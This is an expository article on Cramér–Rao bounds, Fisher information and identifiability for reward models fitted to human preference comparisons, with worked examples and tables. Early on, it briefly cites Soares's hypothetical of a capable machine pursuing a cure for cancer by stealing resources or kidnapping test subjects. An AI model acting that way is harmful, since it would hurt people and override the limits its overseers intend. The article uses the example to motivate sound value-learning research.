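# Cramér–Rao limits on inferring a hidden objective from incomplete human feedback

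## Hidden objectives, choice data and the Cramér–Rao bound

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, so that an AI system can act on it. A developer can't observe the objective directly, but can see which of two answers someone picked, or which route someone drove, and infer the preferences behind the choice. The Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem that statisticians proved in the 1940s, limits how precise this inference can be. Given the type and amount of data and a model that connects the objective to the choices, it gives a lower bound on the variance of a broad class of estimates, regardless of the algorithm or computing power used.

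Researchers usually write the objective as a reward function, which gives each outcome or response a number for how much the person wants it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most human goals come with no score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that it is unclear how to write the goal of scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings.

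A hand-written objective can also do harm through what it omits. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagined an extremely capable machine told to cure cancer. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects, and if prohibitions were added one at a time, the machine would still search for whatever the list omits. Soares suggested that a machine could instead learn values from labelled outcomes, much as a program learns to recognise cats from labelled pictures rather than a hand-written rule. He left open how to find the dimensions along which such data give little information. For example, if the labelled outcomes include happy people and suffering people but no mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, the data do not settle how to rate the dolls. Fisher information, the central quantity in the Cramér–Rao bound, makes it possible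 to calculate an answer to one version of this problem.

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding form of the project: learning an explicit utility function (here equivalent to a reward function) from human behaviour that is good enough for an AI maximizing it to potentially serve people better than they serve themselves. The essay assumes unlimited data and computing power, so it sets aside the risk of acting on an estimate before it has converged. The Cramér–Rao bound applies to that risk. Even unlimited data would not fully determine what people value, because many different values can generate the same behaviour, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out.

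### Reward models

The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they record which response human annotators prefer in each of many pairs, and fit a reward model to these preferences. The reward model is usually a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Third, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers also train the model on the result of the check.

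A reward model is an estimate of the reward function, and Lambert describes it as a proxy for the true objective. Any error in it carries over into the final step. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes a two-part plan for building agents that behave as their users intend, and the first part is to learn the reward function from feedback. The limits of statistical inference apply to this first part.

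These limits matter in practice because human judgment is scarce, so it is useful to know how much a single answer can reveal. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that good preference data are expensive and slow to collect. Christiano and colleagues, whose experiments set the pattern for modern RLHF, had annotators compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. They collected 700 human answers for each simulated robotics task, and their experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

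### From choices to a likelihood

Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Take two responses, A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), and write d = r(A) − r(B) for the reward difference. The model sets the probability p that an annotator chooses A at

p = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Solving for d gives log(p / (1 − p)) = d, so the log-odds of choosing A equal the reward difference. At d = 0, the annotator is equally likely to choose either response. At d = 1, the probability of choosing A is 73%, and at d = 3 it is 95%. The formula fixes the unit of reward, since each additional unit of d multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change d, so comparisons provide information only about reward differences.

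Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of it. One starts by requiring that odds multiply along a chain. If annotators prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, then they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Only the Bradley–Terry model meets this requirement for every set of three items. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic, and the two usually give very similar fits.

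None of this shows that real annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues modified it by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They reasoned that people still make some mistakes when one option is far better than the other, whereas under Bradley–Terry the error rate shrinks towards zero.

A label is one recorded human answer to one comparison. Code it as y = 1 if the annotator chose A and y = 0 if the annotator chose B. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded labels, regarded as a function of the unknown parameter. For one label its logarithm is

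ℓ(d) = y·d − log(1 + exp(d)),

and for independent labels the logarithms add up. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter value at which this total is largest. Developers do the same when they train a reward model: the standard training loss, as Lambert derives it, is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Fitting a reward model is therefore statistical estimation in the ordinary sense. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe human feedback as partial observations of an underlying utility function, which is how a statistician would describe any noisy measurement of a hidden quantity.

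### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks as a function of the parameter, averaged over the data that might have been collected. If the peak is sharp, values slightly to either side of it make the recorded labels much less probable, so the data clearly distinguish them from the best value. Many values fit the labels almost equally well if the peak is broad and flat.

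For the exact definition, write θ for the unknown parameter, f(y; θ) for the probability of observing y, and

s = ∂ log f(y; θ) / ∂θ

for the derivative of the log-likelihood, which statisticians call the score. The Fisher information is the expected value of the squared score when θ is the true value:

I(θ) = E(s²).

Under suitable smoothness conditions, the Fisher information I(θ) equals −E(∂² log f(y; θ) / ∂θ²), the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true parameter. The minus sign makes the result positive, because the expected log-likelihood peaks at the true parameter and so bends downwards there. Information from independent labels adds, so n labels of the same kind carry n·I(θ).

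A reward model has many parameters, θ₁ to θₖ. The score has one component for each, s₁ to sₖ, and the Fisher information is a matrix with E(sᵢ·sⱼ) in row i and column j. Each diagonal entry measures how precisely the data determine one parameter if all the others are known. Each off-diagonal entry measures how similarly changes in two parameters affect the data. If some combination of parameters can change without altering any predicted choice, the Fisher information in that direction is zero. Soares asked how to find the dimensions on which the data give little information. Within a statistical model, these are the directions in which the Fisher information is small.

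*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this approach to language-model rewards. It sets conditions under which the information matrix is invertible, then uses the inverse to derive the estimates' large-sample variances and covariances.

### The bound and its proof

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate. If a developer repeatedly collected the same number of labels under the same conditions and applied the rule each time, the estimates would vary. Their average minus the true value is the bias, and their mean squared distance from their own average is the variance. The standard error is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the estimate. An estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero whatever the true value is. A lower bound on variance needs some condition of this kind, because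 an estimator that always returns 7 has zero variance.

For an unbiased estimator T of a single parameter, based on n independent labels that each carry information I(θ), the Cramér–Rao bound is

Var(T) ≥ 1 / (n·I(θ)).

The standard error is at least 1/√(n·I(θ)), so halving this bound takes four times as many labels. Maurice Fréchet (1943), Georges Darmois (1945), C. R. Rao (1945) and Harald Cramér (1946) published versions of the Cramér–Rao bound.

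The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the squared covariance of two random quantities never exceeds the product of their variances. Let y now stand for the whole data set, f(y; θ) for its probability density and s for its score.

1. Probabilities add up to one, so ∫ f(y; θ) dy = 1 for every θ. Differentiate both sides with respect to θ and move the derivative inside the integral. Because ∂f/∂θ = s·f, the result is ∫ s·f dy = 0, which means that E(s) = 0.
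2. Unbiasedness means that ∫ T(y)·f(y; θ) dy = θ for every θ. Differentiate again, with the derivative inside the integral. T depends on the data alone, so only f changes with θ, and the result is E(T·s) = 1.
3. The covariance of T and s is E(T·s) − E(T)·E(s) = 1 − θ·0 = 1.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 1² ≤ Var(T)·Var(s).
5. Since E(s) = 0, the variance of the score is E(s²), the Fisher information of the whole data set, which for n independent labels is n·I(θ). Dividing by it gives the bound.

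Only step 2 uses unbiasedness, which makes the right-hand side equal to 1. If the estimator's bias varied with θ, the right-hand side would generally be a different number. Steps 1 and 2 both differentiate under the integral. With a fixed number of two-way choices, the integral is a finite sum, so this is valid as long as the choice probabilities vary smoothly with θ. A neural network can still violate other conditions that the theory needs.

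If an estimator is right on average at every value of θ, its average must change one for one with θ. The estimator must therefore depend on features of the data whose probabilities change with θ, and the score captures these features. When the label probabilities barely change with θ, the estimator has to react strongly to small differences in the labels, which also magnifies chance variation.

With several parameters, the bound applies to every weighted sum of them. If c is the vector of weights and J is the total Fisher information matrix, the variance of an unbiased estimate of the weighted sum is at least cᵀJ⁻¹c. Most calculations for reward models need this form, because a reward difference in a model with a linear final layer is such a sum.

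Under the standard conditions, the error of maximum likelihood estimates approaches the Cramér–Rao bound as the number of labels grows. Liu and colleagues give the classical result that the errors become normally distributed, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information. The bound therefore also predicts the actual error fairly well when the model fits and the data set is large enough.

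### One pair of responses, 400 labels

If annotators independently compare a single pair of responses, each choosing A with the same probability p, the unknown parameter is the reward difference d. The first derivative of ℓ(d) is the score, y − p, the label minus its predicted probability. The second derivative is −p(1 − p) whichever answer the annotator chose, so one label carries information p(1 − p) about d.

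The information per label, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With 400 labels and p = 0.5, the total information is 400 × 0.25 = 100, so the standard error of d is at least 1/√100 = 0.10. With p = 0.95, the total is 400 × 0.0475 = 19, and the minimum standard error rises to 1/√19, about 0.23. These are large-sample figures, since no estimator based on a fixed number of labels is exactly unbiased for d.

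| Probability of choosing A | Reward difference | Expected choices of B in 400 | Information per label | Lowest standard error with 400 labels | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 100 | 0.1875 | 0.12 | 534 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1,112 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 20 | 0.0475 | 0.23 | 2,106 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 10,102 |

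Near-unanimous labels give a less precise estimate of the reward difference d than evenly split labels do, even though they give a more precise estimate of p, the probability of choosing A. With 400 labels, the standard error of the estimate of p is 0.011 when p = 0.95 and 0.025 when p = 0.5. But raising d by 0.1 increases p by about 2.5 percentage points near p = 0.5 and by less than half a point near p = 0.95, because the curve flattens as p approaches 1. A small error in p near 0.95 therefore corresponds to a large error in d.

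If A's true advantage d is 2.94, about 20 of the 400 labels should favor B, compared with about 12 if d is 3.48. The data can distinguish these two cases only by this difference of about eight labels. For larger advantages, even that difference disappears. At d = 10, an annotator would choose B about once in 22,000 comparisons, so all 400 labels will almost certainly favor A, as they would at d = 12 or d = 20.

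One-sided choices do show which option is better. At p = 0.95 the reward difference lies almost 13 standard errors above zero, so its sign is clear. The estimate of its size remains imprecise, and a system needs the size to weigh a small chance of a terrible response against a likely modest improvement. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course materials, notes the consequence for data collection that queries with a nearly certain answer provide little information, while the most informative ones have a choice probability near one half.

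### Three questions for any published bound

The figure of 0.10 depends on what the estimator is meant to estimate, the data it uses, and the assumptions behind the calculation. Anyone who calculates such a limit, or judges someone else's, has to identify all three.

The first step is to specify the target, because the same labels give different limits for different quantities. With 400 labels at p = 0.5, the limit on the standard error is 0.10 for the reward difference and 0.025 for the choice probability. There is no finite limit for the reward of response A alone, because comparisons do not determine the common level of the two rewards.

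The example assumes that all 400 answers concern the same pair and that all are recorded. Christiano and colleagues, however, let annotators mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those comparisons out of the database. The limit per recorded label then differs from the limit per question asked, and the refusals themselves might have carried information about the rewards.

The assumptions can change the result just as much. Suppose annotators answer at random exactly 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and follow the Bradley–Terry model otherwise. With 400 labels, the floor for an evenly matched pair rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. For a reward difference of 2.94, it rises from 0.23 to 0.34, because some of the rare choices of B are now random. Matching the original precision at that difference would take more than twice as many labels.

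## Deciding what to estimate and whether comparisons can identify it

Someone fitting a reward model could try to estimate the network's weights, the reward of every outcome, the differences between rewards, the ranking of the outcomes, or the best policy, which is the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward on average. The weights determine the rewards, and in a known environment the rewards determine everything else on the list. But different weights can produce the same rewards, and different rewards can produce the same differences, ranking or best policy.

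After choosing a target, the analyst has to check whether unlimited data would determine it. If not, more labels of the same kind cannot supply the missing information, and a standard error for the target has no meaning until the analyst adds an assumption or changes the target.

### Kinds of identifiability

Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if they give every possible data set the same probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards of 2 and 1 for responses A and B are observationally equivalent to rewards of 7 and 6, because annotators choose A 73% of the time in both cases.

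A parameter value is globally identifiable if no other value is observationally equivalent to it. It is locally identifiable if this holds within some small region around it. Suppose the reward difference is d = θ². Then θ = 2 is not globally identifiable, because θ = −2 predicts the same choices, but it is locally identifiable, because every other value near 2 predicts different choices. Network weights have many more equivalent values, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but none of the rewards.

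A quantity is partially identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of values but not to a single one. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) note that no estimator of an unidentified parameter is consistent, meaning that none is sure to approach the true value as the data grow. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone, so a claim that some method "identifies the reward" needs to define "identifies".

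### Rothenberg's theorem

*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) links local identifiability to Fisher information. If the model satisfies certain regularity conditions and the Fisher information matrix has the same rank at every parameter value near θ₀, then θ₀ is locally identifiable if and only if the matrix is invertible at θ₀. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the information is positive.

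The regularity conditions require that the parameter can vary in every direction, that the set of possible data does not depend on the parameter, that the log-likelihood is smooth, and that the information matrix varies continuously. Bradley–Terry labels meet these conditions if the rewards are smooth functions of the parameter.

If the matrix I(θ₀) is singular, some direction v has vᵀI(θ₀)v = 0. This quantity is the expected square of the score in direction v, so that score is zero for every data set that can occur, and a small step along v leaves the log-likelihood unchanged to first order. If the rank of I(θ) is constant near θ₀, every nearby point also has such a direction, and following these directions traces a curve of observationally equivalent parameter values.

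The rank condition is needed to conclude from a singular information matrix that a parameter is unidentifiable, because there are isolated exceptions. Suppose d = θ³. One label carries information p(1 − p)·9θ⁴ about θ, which is zero at θ = 0, but θ = 0 is still identifiable because every θ gives a different d. The rank condition excludes this case because the rank is 0 at θ = 0 and 1 everywhere else. A nonsingular matrix implies local identifiability without the rank condition.

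A nonsingular information matrix does not guarantee global identifiability. De Carvalho and Slock (2017), in *Cramér–Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation*, studied how to estimate a channel from its output without knowing the input signal. They point out that an unknown scale factor makes the information matrix singular, whereas an unknown sign need not. In the example d = θ², the information at θ = 2 is positive, so the Cramér–Rao bound is finite even though θ = −2 fits equally well.

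The study notes *Rothenberg (1971)* include a global result for exponential families, a class of distributions that covers the Bradley–Terry model with rewards linear in the parameters. In that class, every parameter value is globally identifiable if the information matrix is nonsingular throughout a convex set containing the parameter space.

A model's parameters can be identifiable in principle but not from the comparisons actually collected. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) assumes identifiability for a linear reward and notes that this does not guarantee a full-rank matrix in a finite sample. If both responses in every recorded pair have the same length, for example, the labels carry no information about the weight on length.

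### Singular information and unbiased estimators

If the information matrix is singular, no unbiased estimator of the whole parameter has finite variance. Li and Yeh (2012), in *An Interpretation of the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse of a Singular Fisher Information*, attribute this theorem to Stoica and colleagues.

With two responses, A and B, no estimator of r(A) based on comparison labels is unbiased. An unbiased estimator would have to average 2 when the rewards are 2 and 1, and 7 when they are 7 and 6. But the labels have the same distribution in both cases, so any estimator has the same average in both.

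The score is always zero in a direction without information, so the final inequality in the Cramér–Rao proof becomes 1 ≤ Var(T) × 0, which no finite variance satisfies.

This result does not apply to some functions of the parameter, such as the difference r(A) − r(B). A weighted sum of parameters is one of these exceptions if and only if its value stays the same along every direction with zero information.

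Analysts often restore a finite bound for the whole parameter by adding a constraint, such as setting one reward to zero. De Carvalho and Slock showed that one independent constraint is needed for each independent direction in which the data provide no information. They also warned that different constraints give different bounds.

Suppose three responses A, B and C are equally good and each pair has 400 labels. If r(C) is set to zero, the lowest possible standard error for r(A) is 0.082. If the average of the three rewards is set to zero instead, it is 0.047. The data are the same, but r(A) measures A's advantage over C in the first case and over the average in the second. The lowest possible standard error for r(A) − r(B) is 0.082 under either constraint. Readers therefore can't interpret a published standard error for a single reward without knowing the constraint.

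### What comparisons of responses leave open

In RLHF, annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Let r(x, y) be the reward of response y to prompt x. Adding a number b(x) that depends only on the prompt changes no comparison, because b(x) cancels in the difference between the two rewards. The labels therefore leave one constant per prompt undetermined, or 10,000 constants for a data set with 10,000 prompts.

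*ResponseRank* (2025) describes the same limit using a graph in which items are points and comparisons are the links between them. Rewards are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar comparisons connect. If annotators compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the labels give no direct evidence on whether a good poem is worth more than a good recipe.

A fitted network still gives every response a score, so a developer can compare scores across prompts. But each prompt's scores include a constant that comes from the network's design and training rather than from the annotators. These constants don't change which response scores highest for a given prompt, but they can cause problems if the developer keeps all responses that score above 2, because that cutoff means something different for each prompt.

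The unit of reward is open too, unless the noise level is known. The Bradley–Terry model hides this by assuming a fixed amount of noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examined a model in which a response's value to the annotator varies around a mean r with standard deviation s. The probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

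where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number changes nothing. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict that annotators choose the better response 76% of the time, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. Comparisons alone cannot separate strong preferences expressed carelessly from weak ones expressed carefully. Attention and other unknown human traits raise the same problem in richer models.

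The following table assumes unlimited comparisons within each prompt that connect all its responses, and no restriction on how rewards vary between prompts. In the last column, the noise level is unknown but the same for all comparisons.

| Target | Noise level known | Noise level unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |
| Reward of every response | Open up to one constant per prompt | Also open up to a common scale |
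| Reward difference within a prompt | Identifiable | Open up to a common scale |
| Reward difference between prompts | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |
| Ranking within a prompt | Identifiable | Identifiable |
| Best response to a prompt | Identifiable | Identifiable |

Not knowing the scale of the rewards can matter even when their ranking is clear. In the last step of RLHF, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty.

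Fang and colleagues proved that a second kind of label can fix both the level and the unit. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its value exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the two probabilities of a yes. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, with thresholds of 0 and 1, if 84% of answers are yes at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher one, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If the lower threshold gets 69% instead, z₁ is about 0.5, so the mean r is still 1 but the noise s doubles to 2. The proof requires each threshold to mean the same thing for every response. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, the threshold labels came from other reward models and from language-model judges, so the level and unit reflected those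 scorers rather than human annotators.

### Comparisons of trajectories

When a robot or game-playing agent acts over many steps, annotators compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The reward function gives a number to each transition from one state to the next. A trajectory's return is the sum of these rewards, with each successive reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, the discount factor, which is less than 1.

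*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to the reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level, these changes depend on which trajectories annotators see.

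If annotators compare all possible fragments, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This result requires comparisons between fragments of different lengths. Comparing a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, directly reveals the transition's reward.

If annotators see only complete trajectories from a starting state, their comparisons leave more of the reward function undetermined. The rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach are arbitrary, and so is any potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in one intermediate state and zero elsewhere. Entering that state adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it one step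 later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two changes cancel. A fitted reward function could therefore assign a high reward to reaching that state even when the annotators do not care about it.

Noise in the labels is useful because it can reveal the size of differences in return. If annotators always chose the trajectory with the higher return, their choices would reveal only the order of the returns. At a minimum, the scale of the reward would be undetermined, and in some environments the reward could be identified only up to any transformation that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero. With Bradley–Terry noise, how often annotators choose the trajectory with the lower return shows how far apart the two returns are. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so an analyst who assumes the wrong form will infer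 differences whose sizes the data do not support.

By their test, ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every reward function compatible with the data gives the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity due to potential shaping is harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in the same environment, because shaping never changes which policies are best. Most of the data sources they studied leave only harmless ambiguity for this purpose. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because the order of outcomes does not determine which gambles are worth taking.

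An ambiguity in the reward that was harmless during training can become harmful in a new environment, because transitions that were impossible may become possible, and the old comparisons don't constrain their rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result for data that reveal only a policy, such as demonstrations. If rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, then wherever an action's transition probabilities differ in the new environment, the learned expected reward for that action can be any number.

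### Preferences driven by regret

Skalse and colleagues' results on trajectory comparisons assume that people judge a trajectory by its summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge it by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. If every step has a reward of −1, two steps towards a goal and two steps away from it both sum to −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts indifference. A model based on regret predicts that people prefer the steps towards the goal, which have zero regret, to the steps away, which have positive regret.

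Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons lead to a reward function with the same set of best policies as the true one. This is a weaker demand than recovering the reward itself. They proved that the regret model meets it, with or without noise in the labels:

1. With unlimited comparisons of all pairs of segments, a fitted reward function must reproduce every choice probability.
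2. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise. The segments that win or tie every comparison, in the sense that annotators choose them at least half the time, are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
3. The actions in these segments are the optimal actions in each state, and they determine the set of best policies.
4. The true and fitted reward functions give the same choice probabilities, so they have the same optimal segments and the same best policies.

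Summed reward can fail the same test in three ways. One occurs when annotators choose without noise and outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. Annotators who compare outcomes rank the prize above 0 and 0 above −10, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10.

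Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every step, because the constant cancels out, and noise does not help. The constant matters when a task can end after different numbers of steps. If it turns a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Skalse and colleagues escape this problem by allowing comparisons between segments of different lengths, whereas Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths, so the two results are compatible.

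The remaining failure concerns segments of a single step, which cannot reveal the discount factor. Skalse and colleagues take that factor as known.

The proof supports the regret model only if people choose by regret, which requires them to recognise good play. Knox and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared short segments of a delivery task on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and led to policies that better matched the true objective. This evidence comes from one simple task in which people could easily see the best route.

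The distinction may matter less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both segments start in the same state and run to the end, and when the current state and action fully determine the next state. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if each added word or word fragment counts as an action.

### Working with every compatible reward

When the data are compatible with several reward functions, a developer can collect different feedback or add assumptions until only one remains, or keep the whole set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticize most existing methods for picking an arbitrary compatible reward function and treating it as the true one. The test of Skalse and colleagues detects this danger but gives only a yes or no answer, so it does not distinguish a trivial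 loss from a serious one.

Lazzati and Metelli start with the set of all reward functions compatible with the feedback. They use a loss L(r, x) to measure how bad decision x is if r is the true reward function, and choose the decision whose largest loss over the set is smallest. That worst-case loss measures how inadequate the feedback is for making the decision.

In one illustration, a simulated person values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more reward the person gets from a policy of always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave a set of reward functions that give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the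 range includes zero, the feedback does not determine which policy the person prefers.

The guarantee depends on which reward functions the analyst includes in the set. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. Without a bound like this, the worst-case loss could be infinite. The approach is also cautious by design, because it gives implausible reward functions as much influence as plausible ones.

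Their analysis of finite data separates two sources of error. With high probability, their algorithm's loss is at most the worst-case loss plus a margin ε, and the number of sampled trajectories it needs grows roughly as 1/ε². More data of the same kind reduce ε, which is the only part a Cramér–Rao bound covers, but do not change the worst-case loss.

### Signs of non-identifiability in practice

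A developer can look for non-identifiability by training the same reward model several times. Observationally equivalent reward functions predict the same choices, so the refitted models make the same predictions on held-out comparisons but assign different rewards. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore no evidence that the rewards are right. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) makes the related point that accurate predictions on familiar data do not necessarily lead to a well-aligned system.

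Refits can also disagree for other reasons. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one answer to the question of who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this variation to limited preference data and the randomness of training.

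Simple checks help separate these explanations. Subtracting one response's score from another's for the same prompt removes the undetermined constant, and dividing by a typical difference removes the undetermined scale. If the refits then agree, they differed only in level and unit. If they still disagree, the developer can retrain on larger samples of the same kind of comparison. Sampling error should shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, while disagreement due to non-identifiability need not shrink at all. To reduce that disagreement, annotators have to make comparisons that the original data lacked, such as between responses that differ in a feature that both responses in each original pair shared.

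## Calculating the information in a set of comparisons

Once the target is identifiable, an analyst can calculate how precisely a given set of labels can determine it. The calculation is simplest when the record contains every answer, the labels are independent and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. It needs only the list of comparisons and a guess at the choice probabilities, so a developer can do it before paying for any labels.

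### Rewards that are linear in features

Suppose the reward of a response is a weighted sum of k known features, such as its length or its number of factual errors, with unknown weights w. For a neural reward model, Liu and colleagues use the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response as the features. For a comparison of responses A and B, let x be the features of A minus those of B. The reward difference is then d = wᵀx, and fitting the model is logistic regression on these feature differences.

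As in the single-pair example, the score of one label with respect to d is y − p. Since d = wᵀx, the score with respect to the weights is the vector (y − p)x. The Fisher information matrix is the expected value of this vector times its own transpose. The expected value of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), so one label carries the information p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Independent labels add, which gives the total

J = Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ,

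with one term for each label. The factor p(1 − p) is the label's information about the reward difference, and xxᵀ distributes it over the weights.

The curvature is the same for either answer, so the observed information (the curvature for the labels actually obtained) equals the Fisher information at any given weights. The curvature matrix that logistic regression software computes is therefore J.

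The full procedure has five steps:

1. Write the target as a weighted sum cᵀw. For a reward difference, c is the feature difference between the two responses, whether or not anyone compared them.
2. List the feature difference x and the choice probability p for every label. Before any data exist, p = 0.5 throughout gives a floor that holds for any rewards, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25.
3. Add up the matrices p(1 − p)xxᵀ to get J.
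4. If J is singular, check that the labels still identify the target.
5. Calculate cᵀJ⁻¹c, or its counterpart for a singular matrix, and take the square root. The result is the lowest possible standard error of an unbiased estimate.

Published formulas differ in whether they sum or average the information over labels. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) defines the information matrix as an average, so its bounds divide by the number of labels, n, at the end. Mixing the two conventions makes the standard error wrong by a factor of √n.

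### Separate items and the comparison graph

On a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, each model has its own reward. This is a special case of the linear model, with one feature per item that equals 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The feature difference for a comparison of items i and j is 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

Let g be the number of labels on a pair multiplied by p(1 − p) for that pair. Adding up the matrices gives a J with these entries:

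- The diagonal entry for item i is the sum of g over all pairs that include i.
- The entry in row i and column j is −g for that pair, or zero if nobody compared the two items.

This matrix is the weighted Laplacian of the comparison graph, in which the link between two compared items has weight g. Every row sums to zero, so J is singular. The direction without information adds the same constant to every reward.

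A graph can also have several components, which are groups of items with no comparisons between one group and another. Each component then has its own undetermined constant, so the labels determine the difference between two items only if both are in the same component, linked either directly or through a chain of other items.

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses an analogy with electrical networks that makes small cases easy to calculate by hand. If each compared pair is a wire with resistance 1/g, the lowest possible variance of an estimated reward difference is the effective resistance between the two items. Resistances add along a chain. When separate routes join the same two items, the reciprocals of their resistances add.

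### Three equally good items

Suppose A, B and C are equally good, and annotators have given 100 labels on A–B and 100 on B–C. Each pair has g = 100 × 0.25 = 25 and a resistance of 1/25 = 0.04. A and C are connected only through B, so the resistances add. The variance of the estimated difference between A and C is therefore at least 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the standard error is at least 0.28.

Another 100 labels on A–C add a direct route with g = 25. The route through B contributes 1/0.08 = 12.5, so the total is 37.5 and the lowest possible standard error falls to 1/√37.5 = 0.16. If the developer instead splits the new labels evenly between the two existing pairs, each pair has g = 37.5. The variance is then at least 2/37.5 = 0.053, and the standard error is at least 0.23.

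| Labels on A–B | Labels on B–C | Labels on A–C | Lowest standard error, A minus B | Lowest standard error, A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

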